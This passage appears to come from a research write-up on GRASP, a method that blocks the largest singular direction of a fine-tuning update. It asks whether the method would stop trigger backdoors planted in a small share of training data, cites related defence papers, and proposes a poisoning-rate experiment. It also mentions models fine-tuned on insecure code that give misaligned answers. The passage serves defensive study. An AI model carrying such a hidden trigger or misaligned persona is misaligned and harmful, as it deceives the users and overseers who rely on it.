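Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried a direction computed from answers that a judge had labelled as aligned or misaligned. The insecure-code model gave 3.3% misaligned answers after two epochs with this direction, and none after two or three epochs with GRASP. At least in this experiment, the unlabelled direction worked no worse than the labelled one.

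None of the three experiments tests a trigger attack. The unwanted persona was in every example of the insecure-code and medical data, and right-leaning posts made up 70% of the Reddit data, but a trigger might be in only 1% of the examples. If the trigger pushes the weights as strongly in each of those examples as the persona does in the calculation above, its average strength over the dataset is 100 times smaller, and the bound falls from 0.8 to −19, which guarantees nothing. The largest direction could then belong to the task, in which case GRASP would impede learning the task and leave the backdoor in place.

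They suggest checking for a large gap between the first and second singular values. The first was on average 2.3 times as large as the second on the medical data and 2.8 times as large on the Reddit data. This check may not be informative for triggers. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares ordinary and backdoored updates to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text. The singular values were nearly identical under every attack, but the backdoor had changed where a few of the directions pointed. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, therefore targets those directions instead of the one with the largest singular value.

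*GradSentry* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that one direction is enough. It argues that a poisoned example's gradient spreads over several directions because the example has to preserve normal behaviour and teach the trigger at the same time, and it uses this spread to filter out poisoned examples before training. This does not strictly contradict GRASP, because many examples can share one direction even if each also has others. GRASP can also block several directions if a clear gap in the singular values shows how many to block.

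*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds a backdoor's direction by averaging the difference between a network's activations on clean images and on the same images with the trigger. The paper explicitly does not offer this as a defence, because a defender would have to know the trigger.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes a defence for language models, but it too compares triggered and ordinary inputs to find the direction to remove. Removing that direction from the weights also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because the direction overlapped with refusal. The proposed method therefore adjusts the edit to protect refusals. Blocking a direction without knowing what it represents could cause similar damage that goes unnoticed.

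Further fine-tuning on a clean task is also an unreliable alternative. According to an analysis in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), a LoRA update suppresses a backdoor if the update is strong enough to change the model's decisions and its main directions fit the clean task but barely overlap with the trigger's. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot check the overlap.

A literature search up to late 2026 found no experiment that tested GRASP on a trigger attack. A fairly simple experiment could plant a known trigger at several poisoning rates, compute the trigger's direction from pairs of inputs with and without it, and measure how closely the largest direction of ΔW matches. If the calculation above is right, the match should be poor at a poisoning rate of 1% and improve as the rate rises.
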